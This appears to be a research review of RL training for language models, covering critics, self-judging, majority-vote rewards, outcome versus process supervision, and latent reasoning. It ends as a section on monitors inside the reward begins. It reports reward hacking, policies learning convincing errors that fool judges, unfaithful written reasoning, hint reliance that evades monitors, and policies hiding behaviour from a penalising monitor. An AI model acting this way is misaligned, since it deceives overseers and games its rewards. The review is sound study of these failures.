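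A critic could still affect how quickly the policy finds such a flaw. Accurate credit for individual tokens might help the policy find it sooner, while a bad critic might slow all learning, including the learning of hacks. GRPO also lacks the critic's predictions, which could help developers investigate because a sudden rise partway through an answer would show which tokens training had come to associate with reward.

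### Do models hack more with a critic or without one?

The most direct evidence comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues' *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). They trained four models on Anthropic's dialogues with GRPO and with two methods that use a critic, PPO and the older A2C (advantage actor-critic). They defined hacking as a rise in the reward model's score while a judge model preferred the answers less often. In a collapse, both measures fell sharply.

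| Model | PPO (critic) | A2C (critic) | GRPO (no critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking | Hacking, then collapse | Mild divergence late in training |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse | Hacking, then collapse | Mild hacking late in training |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Neither | Sustained hacking |
| Qwen3-4B | Neither | Neither | Neither |

GRPO training never collapsed, which suggests that the critic contributed to the collapses. But reward hacking still occurred without a critic. With GRPO, Llama's win rate against the starting model fell from about 68% to 52% while the reward kept rising.

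The comparison was not designed to isolate the critic. GRPO's learning rate for Llama was ten times PPO's, and its run on Gemma2-2B was less than half as long. The fairest comparison is on Gemma2-9B, where PPO and GRPO used the same policy learning rate and amount of data. PPO's win rate fell to zero, while GRPO showed only mild hacking.

Even that difference may be due less to the critic than to the size of the rewards. Fu and colleagues prevented PPO's collapses without removing the critic, by compressing the rewards into the range from 0 to 1. They suspect that very large rewards make the critic unstable. GRPO limits the effect of extreme rewards when it divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of five answers, no advantage can exceed 2, however high the reward.

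Reward hacking also varies among methods without a critic. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three such methods on a reward with an extreme flaw: GRPO, DAPO and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. GRPO was by far the most robust in a 2-billion-parameter model. With 8 billion parameters, DAPO was about as robust as GRPO, and both did much better than RLOO. The paper attributes GRPO's robustness to its scaling of the rewards, which dilutes extreme values.

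No published experiment seems to have changed only the critic and measured reward hacking. A fair test could compare PPO with Dr. GRPO on the same faulty check, with the same number of answers per question, the same learning rate and the same limits on the reward. It would also have to continue both runs after the reward stops rising, since a model that learns more slowly may not have found the flaw yet.

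## What happens when a model judges its own answers during training?

GRPO removes the critic, but something still has to score every answer. Some developers also remove the outside scorer, so the policy grades its own answers and learns from those grades.

Having a model judge its own answers avoids the need for human labels and a second model. The risk is that the policy and its judge share the same mistakes. A model that solves a problem with a faulty method will probably also mark answers that use that method as correct.

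### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed training a model on its own grades because a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, a fixed model wrote new prompts and the policy wrote four answers to each. The policy then graded every answer from 0 to 5, with points for qualities such as relevance, coverage and clarity. The best and worst answers to a prompt formed a preference pair, and the researchers trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. The new policy wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

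After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo 20.4% of the time, up from 9.9%. The model also became slightly better at judging, and its choice between two answers matched the human ranking 81.7% of the time, up from 78.7%. Most of its improvement at grading came before the loop began, when training on grading examples raised that figure from 65.1% to 78.7%.

The average answer also more than doubled in length. Judges tend to give longer answers higher scores, so some of the improvement could be padding. People preferred the later models too, but the raters were the researchers themselves, and they used only 50 prompts. Yuan and colleagues left open whether the loop can lead to reward hacking. This is hard to settle for open-ended requests because they have no answer key.

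### Errors that become more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar loop on school mathematics, using an answer key to check whether the answers the judge accepted were correct, but not to train the model. Gemma-3-12B wrote four answers to each question and judged them without a reference answer, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. So that the model would make mistakes, Zhou used an answer format that suppressed reasoning, which held accuracy to about 24%.

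The table shows results before and after training for five runs that differed only in random seed. The last column comes from a second judge, Qwen3-4B, which was not used in training.

| Run | Answers Gemma accepted | Answers that were correct | Wrong answers Qwen3-4B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 62% |
| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 64% |
| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% | 35% → 31% |
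| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% | Not tested |
| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% | Not tested |

In three runs, Gemma's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points while its accuracy hardly changed. The other two runs showed no inflation, so a developer who ran the loop only once could have missed the problem.

The last column makes it unlikely that Gemma had simply become a more lenient judge, because Qwen3-4B, which had not changed, also accepted far more of the wrong answers from the first two runs. In a related experiment with Qwen3-4B as the policy, Zhou kept a frozen copy of the original judge, which accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The policy had learned to write more convincing errors. These were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, unlike the empty openings that fooled the judge in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

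The possible damage depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers it rejects, then

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) f − a m

The gap can never exceed 1 − a, so at 20% accuracy the judge can overstate the policy's performance by up to 80 points. For Qwen3-4B the gap reached 74. When the same model could reason before answering, on a related set of problems, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was 9 points. Self-judging on school mathematics is therefore safer than the main results suggest, but the danger should return on any task that the policy usually gets wrong.

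### Solving the problem before judging the answer

The most informative comparison used Qwen3-4B to judge the wrong answers from the first two Gemma runs. When it was shown each answer and graded it, it accepted 62% and 64% of them, respectively. When it first had to solve the problem without seeing the answer, and could accept only an exact match with its own, it accepted 0.5% and 1.0%.

A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems, which puts the limit at roughly 7%. Zhou also told the judge to recompute the solution with the policy's answer in view, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. That is about ten times the limit, so the policy's answer must have influenced the judge's own solution. The figure fell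 to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, even though the policy's answer was still in view.

Some of the difference may come from extra computation. In the Gemma experiment, the judge had 256 tokens to grade an answer, but 2,048 tokens and full reasoning to solve the problem. A fair test would give both tasks the same budget.

Adding more judges helped much less. Zhou combined judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepted an answer only if all three approved. After self-training, this panel still accepted 55% of the Qwen policy's wrong answers in one run, and an average of 65% over three runs. If the judges' errors had been independent, the 55% would have been 47%, so shared errors added about eight points. Most of the failure came from each judge's tendency to accept plausible answers.

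When the panel supplied the reward, the policy learned to produce answers that all three judges accepted. The share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. Zhou therefore blames how developers ask judges to evaluate answers rather than the number of judges. If every judge scores how plausible an answer looks, a more plausible error raises all their scores, and no rule for counting approvals can prevent that.

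Solving first also prevented the inflation when used as a training reward. In three Gemma runs, the judge accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers throughout, but the policy's accuracy stayed at 21% to 26%.

The method also needs a judge that is good enough at the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges select the best of 16 programs. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the overestimate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method does not yet extend to open-ended requests like those in the original self-rewarding experiment, where two good answers may not match.

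### Rewarding agreement

A policy can also produce its own reward without grading its answers. It answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. If five attempts at a problem give 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the three answers of 12 get the reward, even if the correct answer is 15.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this majority vote with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 answers per question. At its peak, the model's accuracy on held-out competition problems was roughly double what it had been before training. With two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as one trained with the answer key.

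With the hardest training set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward and its KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text and then gave nearly the same final answer to every question, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

The early gains are harder to explain. For a single question, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the vote drives the model towards whichever answer was most likely at the start, right or wrong. However, a training step combines many questions, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

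They tested this by reversing about 20% of the answer key's verdicts. When they chose which verdicts to reverse at random, the average update still pointed in the same direction as with the correct key. When they chose by answer length, the cosine between the average update and the one from the correct key fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Majority votes had a similar effect to random errors. The difference between random and patterned mistakes also matters for fixed checks.

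Voting still did not fully replace an answer key. After 20 steps, the share of test problems on which most of the model's answers were correct had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting, and to 84.5% with the key. Wilson and colleagues did not analyse longer training, but the model's outputs became sharply more random after step 15, which may be an early sign of the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. If the model gave every question the same answer, all questions would share that error, so it would not cancel out.

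Shafayat and colleagues found that collapse came sooner with harder questions. An easier training set also led to collapse, but only after more than two passes through the data. A model trained on only the easiest third of DAPO did not collapse in three passes, although by then its answers agreed so often that it had little left to learn. Training on 30 test questions was also stable, probably for the same reason, since a method without a critic gets no signal when rewards are identical.

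Developers can stop training at the peak if they have a small labelled set to detect it. They can also use fixed votes from the starting model. This made training much more stable and gave comparable accuracy, so updating the votes added little except instability. *Co-rewarding* (2025) instead takes the vote from answers to a rephrased version of the question. This kept the votes accurate in three Qwen models where ordinary voting led to a sharp decline.

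Other experiments suggest that collapse is common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that performance rose and then fell with every self-derived reward tested, including rewards for confidence. When it fell depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its accuracy. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics remained stable during long training with majority voting.

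### What a model inherits from an outside judge

When a model doesn't judge its own answers, another language model of about the same size often does. Yue and Vance (2026) examined what such a judge passes on to the model being trained in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer.

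At its default setting, the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the policy never learned to abstain. So Yue and Vance made it stricter until it accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At that setting, it rejected any answer it rated less than about 98% likely to be correct.

Llama then stopped answering questions about the capitals of former states. Before training, it always named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire. Afterwards it answered "I don't know", as it did for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right former-state capital 94% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

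The cause was a few of the judge's verdicts. Llama had correctly answered twelve of the 750 training questions about former states, and the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused to answer 31% of the test questions about former states' capitals when none of the twelve were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were.

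The judge's verdicts on individual answers had little effect on new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy learned that answer only for that question. Even training with the answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred on new questions. A policy facing a new question has no access to the judge, so it can use only its own confidence and what it has learned about that kind of question.

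Five judges from different developers rejected the same answers, so taking a majority vote did not correct the error. At the same strictness, the vote still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two policies went on to refuse 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they could name.

Yue and Vance then removed the judge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the answer key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table gives the results for Llama on one of the three question sets. The score is 100 if every answer is right, and "I don't know" counts as 50.

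| Source of the reward | Score on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 80.7 | – |
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 84.2 | 0% |
| The policy's own earlier votes | 82.9 | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, default setting | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |

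Across both policies and all three question sets, the policy's own votes scored on average only 0.2 points below the answer key. The gap was larger where the policy was overconfident. On one set, Qwen's answers were usually wrong even when 20 of 32 samples agreed, and its votes scored 3.4 points below the key. A stricter agreement threshold fixed this, but finding the right one requires some labelled questions.

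This is good evidence for removing an outside judge of similar size, at least for short factual questions, but not for removing a much stronger one. Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average than the policy's own votes and did not cause the refusals.

### When is the merger itself the problem?

Pass rates can also become inflated when the judge is separate from the policy, so combining the two is not the only cause. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen policies on school mathematics against frozen, separate judges. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 62% to 100% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy's acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78% while its accuracy stayed at 61%. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that was correct until the last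 line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

Zhou also trained a Qwen policy against a Llama judge. Pass rate and accuracy still ended about 40 points apart, compared with 53 to 64 points when Qwen policies judged themselves. In both studies, the error came from asking a judge whether a finished answer looked right. That error remains when one model is both policy and judge, and using a separate judge at best reduces it.

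Majority voting is different because the policy can change the standard by which training rewards it. If it gives a wrong answer often enough, training starts to reward that answer. Shafayat and colleagues isolate this effect well, because their fixed and updated votes came from the same original model. Only the updated votes led to collapse, so here the merger does create a failure. Yue and Vance also used fixed votes, along with a much stronger KL penalty and only 120 training steps, which probably explains why none of their 18 runs with the policy's own votes collapsed.

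Self-judging may be safer when it only supplements a reward that the policy cannot influence. In *StraTA* (2026), a method for training agents, the policy's verdicts on its own steps had a small weight alongside a reward for the final outcome. The verdicts' accuracy, measured against GPT-5.5, rose from 72.6% to 90.1% over 50 training steps. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier for mathematical proofs and uses it to teach a proof-writing model to check its own work. A further check tests whether the faults the verifier reports are real.

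A separate judge is the worse choice when it is about as capable as the policy and has to be strict. It then has little knowledge that the policy lacks, and its rejection of a few answers can lead the policy to refuse a whole category of questions. Developers can check for this risk before training by having the judge grade answers on which nearly all the policy's samples agree, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. After training, they have to count refusals for each kind of question too, because overall accuracy and abstention rates looked normal in Yue and Vance's runs even when the policy had stopped answering most questions in a category.

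## Does training on the final result alone remove the errors of the intermediate steps?

A fixed check or a majority vote scores only the final answer, so the policy gets no direct feedback on the steps that led to it. This is a form of end-to-end training, in which one system trained on the final result replaces a series of stages that people specified separately.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) divides a modern self-driving system into three stages: perception, which finds the other road users; prediction, which estimates where they will go; and planning, which chooses the car's path. Each stage passes its results to the next in a format that engineers chose. If the format has no place for a ball rolling into the road, the planner never receives that information. Errors also compound, so if each stage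 is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

An end-to-end system has no hand-made format that could leave out the ball, and its later layers can learn to compensate for the earlier layers' mistakes. But it may reach the right result through faulty steps. Training discourages a bad step only when the result is also bad, so a bad step that happens to produce the right result gets the full reward. The same step may fail in a situation that training did not cover.

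### Right answers with wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest early test of whether training on the final result alone removes errors in the intermediate steps. It compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final result, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step, by training a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school word problems.

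In the outcome version, the model was given five worked examples and generated 96 solutions to each problem. It then trained on the solutions with the right final answer, for up to five rounds. In the process version, it trained on solutions that people had written step by step. Human annotators then read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each model. The reasoning error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

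| Training | Method of choosing among 96 test solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |
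| Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on final answers | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two models reached the right answer almost equally often, but the one trained on final answers made far more mistakes in its intermediate steps. A developer who measured only final answers would have missed this. The size of the gap is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators have to find a mistake and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. For the model trained on human-written steps, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

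In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses in two days. The outcome-trained model correctly answered 12, but wrote in its working that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers picked this example because it was bad, but it shows that a model can multiply the right numbers while giving a nonsensical explanation.

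The result in the last row of the table is the most surprising, because that model also never trained on human-written steps. Its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched human labels of individual steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. The reward model therefore supplied much of the feedback on steps that a direct check of the answer did not provide. Replacing a reward model with a fixed check can remove this feedback along with the reward model's errors.

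The benefit may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that in other domains, undesirable steps can improve the final result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better satisfaction ratings.

### Why labels for each step help

Outcome supervision looked nearly as good as process supervision at producing right answers until researchers compared them on harder problems with more data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps.

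The chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process-trained reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models. A large reward model replaced the human labelers and labeled either each step or the whole solution. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model still gave better results than checking only the final answer, which also accepts solutions that are right by luck.

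The remaining advantage probably comes from knowing where the mistake is. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong provides little information. Lightman and colleagues think this also explains the earlier result, because in their experiments too, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

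The model that wrote the solutions was not trained with reinforcement learning, and its solutions were graded by the final answer. The results therefore show that step labels help a reward model find right answers, but not that a policy trained on those labels would reason more soundly.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, with good enough data coverage, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. It suggests that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms rather than from an inherent difficulty of outcome supervision. That factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as much data.

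### Do current models use the reasoning they write?

A model can also write reasoning that has little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained with a fixed check on 40 kinds of puzzle and other reasoning tasks. They cut the model's reasoning short after each token and made it answer immediately. If the full reasoning has T tokens, pₖ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens and p_T is its probability after all of them, then

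causal importance = average over k of JS( pₖ, p_T )

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. If the model is 90% sure of its answer before it starts reasoning and stays 90% sure throughout, the causal importance is zero.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could follow the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini read the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer both times.

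Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On the tasks where both measures had ended up low, direct answers were about five percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, answers with reasoning were about 18 points more accurate. The model had therefore learned some tasks without needing its written reasoning, so on those tasks the reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached its answers.

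This changed on eight of the worst tasks when the researchers first added a short supervised stage, training the model on reasoning written by o3-mini without the final answers. With 512 examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.75 instead of below 0.1, and causal importance at about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Accuracy also improved. Even two to eight examples raised sufficiency to about 0.5.

Adding either measure to the reward also improved both without lowering accuracy. A policy could have raised sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, but the improvement remained after the researchers removed such repetitions. However, this approach puts training pressure on the written reasoning, which carries its own risks.

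Other evidence suggests that the problem depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were extremely rare in competition mathematics but common when models had to predict which of two responses people preferred. This difference makes sense because a guess between two responses is right half the time, while a guess at a number is almost never right. However, the paper judged reasoning in the preference task by its similarity to human critiques, so it may have counted some good but unusual reasons as flawed.

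Training on the final result alone can even improve a model's understanding of intermediate steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models rewarded only for their final judgments became better at finding the first mistake in a piece of work. The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, than in mathematics. An agent often fails because it left something out, so there may be no single wrong step to find.

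Rewarding steps can introduce different errors. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared step rewards with outcome rewards on a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The model wrote long, self-contradictory solutions when only steps were rewarded, and made more mistakes in derivations and arithmetic when only the outcome was rewarded. Combining the two rewards led to the fewest severe errors.

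DeepSeek met the same problem when it trained a model to check proofs. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept invalid proofs as correct. DeepSeek therefore trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. But the reward depended on whether the score matched an expert's, which moved the error from the proof to the criticism of it. The verifier could earn full marks by inventing faults in a proof that was wrong for other reasons.

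When DeepSeek also rewarded the verifier for listing faults that a second model judged to be real, the average quality of its criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores it gave remained equally accurate. The second model both helped determine the reward and measured the improvement, so the real gain may be smaller.

### What R1-Zero lost without the supervised stage

DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit the strategies a model could discover, so it trained R1-Zero without human-written reasoning. The model became much more accurate, reaching 86.7% on AIME 2024 with a majority vote over many answers. It also learned to check its work, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common over training.

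Its reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response. The base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages, and a solution that mixed them earned as much reward as a clear one in English.

For R1, DeepSeek restored the supervised stage, first training the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. During reinforcement learning, it added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Another supervised stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and about 200,000 other examples. DeepSeek had removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code from the reasoning examples. The final stage also used reward models for helpfulness and safety.

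The table uses results from *DeepSeek-R1* to show how performance changed. All figures are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first readable examples | After reinforcement learning on reasoning | After the larger supervised stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| American mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
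| Chinese mathematics olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |

R1 became much better at following instructions, but it never regained R1-Zero's scores on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. Making the reasoning more readable may have caused some of that loss, though the training stages also changed many other things.

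DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a smaller model that had already learned from the readable examples. Despite those examples, the model's reasoning mixed languages more and more as reinforcement learning continued without the reward. With the reward, the language stayed consistent, mathematics scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

Removing the supervised stage avoided the limits that human examples might have imposed on R1-Zero, but it made the model's reasoning hard to read. Fixing that does not guarantee that the reasoning shows how the model reached its answer.

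### Learning to drive from the wrong clues

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy what an expert did in recorded situations. A driving network, for example, may learn from camera images and the driver's steering and braking. These recordings don't show what the driver was reacting to.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This works well on recordings, because the human driver has already braked. On the road, the light stays off until the network brakes, so a pedestrian ahead may not make it stop. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian instead.

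Causal confusion occurs when a policy trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions but doesn't cause them. Extra information can therefore make the policy worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this in the video game Pong by displaying the previous action as a number on the screen. A network trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played the game.

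They also cite another team's driving experiment in a simulator based on a video game. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance the other network did and had almost twice as many collisions. Testing on more recordings cannot reveal this error, because the expert is driving in all of them.

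To solve this, they trained one network that could work with any combination of inputs. They then either let it act with different combinations or asked the expert about situations in which the combinations led to different actions. Either method can show that the brake light is irrelevant, but both need information that the recordings do not contain.

Tests of end-to-end driving systems had a similar weakness. The nuScenes dataset contains recorded drives, and researchers often scored a system by how close its planned path was to the human driver's. Zhai and colleagues built a simple network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera images or laser measurements. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used images or laser measurements.

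Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that end-to-end planners also relied mainly on the car's own motion when they had access to it. Most scenes in the nuScenes dataset are simple, so continuing the car's current motion is usually close to what the human driver did. A planner could therefore score well without using the cameras.

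This was still a problem in 2025. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) reports that about 75% of nuScenes consists of simple, straight driving. When the researchers set the speed reading to zero, the planning error of VAD, an existing end-to-end system, rose by more than 800%. A false speed reading should increase the error of any planner that uses speed, so the rise alone does not prove that VAD learned a bad shortcut. But the researchers' own planner, which processes the scene and the car's motion separately, was much less affected. It also drove better than VAD with disturbed readings in a simulator where the planner's actions affected what happened next.

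*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes these failures as a persistent risk of imitation learning. Some robots, for example, learn to associate actions with the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. The paper notes that each form has needed its own fix, and that the general remedy, asking an expert for more demonstrations during training, is expensive. Researchers also disagree about the cause. One earlier study attributed the failures to feedback, in which a policy's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations, rather than to causal confusion.

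None of these experiments compares an end-to-end planner with a modular one that has the same sensors. A modular planner that receives the car's speed and past path could learn the same shortcut, so dividing the system into stages might not prevent it. With a modular system, however, engineers could check whether the perception stage had found the pedestrian. End-to-end training removes mistakes in the hand-made format between stages, but mistakes can move into the learned connection between what the car senses and what it does, where they are harder to inspect.

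### Reasoning without words

Developers can also remove the written reasoning. A language model normally turns its internal state into a token, adds the token to the text and continues. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model feeds its last hidden state, a long list of numbers, back in as the next input. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps and then writes its answer. Training does not directly supervise these hidden steps.

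Hidden reasoning takes fewer steps than written reasoning and costs less to run. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that hidden reasoning can do better on tasks that require backtracking or exploring several possibilities. It also eliminates mixed languages and misleading explanations, since the reasoning is not written out. But the model can still take a wrong step, and people can no longer read and correct it.

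How much developers lose depends on how much the text revealed about the model's reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* argues that a decisive part of the reasoning often happens in hidden states, even when the model writes out its steps. Yu and colleagues' results support this for tasks where the model had settled on its answer before writing anything.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared the two forms of reasoning directly. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on it. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the hint but a different answer without it. The monitor saw only the version with the hint.

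In mathematics, the model's reliance on the hint was often visible in its written reasoning. Its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time when it had relied on the hint, compared with 4% otherwise. On commonsense questions, where a model can find plausible reasons for almost any answer, the reasoning failed to mention the chosen answer in only 26% of the cases with reliance and 7% of those without.

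For hidden reasoning, the researchers tried to translate the hidden states into words. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers, on the model's internal activity at the final answer. The table shows how well the monitors worked on datasets not used to train them. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Form of reasoning | Mathematics, text monitor | Mathematics, probe | Commonsense questions, text monitor | Commonsense questions, probe |
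|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Hidden (CODI) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Hidden, with each step supervised (SIM-CoT) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, probes recovered most of what developers lost, but they were less reliable on the commonsense questions. Flagging every answer that matched the hint scored about 0.6 on those questions, so some of the monitors added nothing beyond that rule. SIM-CoT trains each hidden step to correspond to a written one, but this process supervision did not make the model easier to monitor. On commonsense questions, its built-in translator turned every hidden step into an uninformative phrase beginning with "People".

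A readable translation also needs testing. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers should change or remove hidden states and measure the effect on the answer, instead of treating a recognisable pattern as an explanation. Yu and colleagues' experiment showed that written reasoning needs the same kind of test.

Ferreira and colleagues used one model with a billion parameters and deliberately trained it to rely on hints, so larger models that acquire such habits naturally may behave differently. Their probes also learned from labelled examples of the behaviour they had to find, whereas a language model with no special training detected reliance on hints by reading the written mathematics, with a score of 0.87. A person reading the same text might also notice a problem nobody had thought to look for, which a probe trained on hints would probably miss.

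## What happens when the monitor becomes part of the model it watches?

The text monitors and probes in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments only watched the model, so they could not change what it did. Developers give up that separation when they ask the model to report on itself or add a separate monitor's output to the training reward.

A model that reports on itself may be too lenient, and self-rewarding training carries a similar risk. But a self-report can be used only to warn people, without affecting training. When a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, the policy can avoid a penalty by behaving better or by making the same behaviour harder to detect.

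### Rating an action the model has just taken

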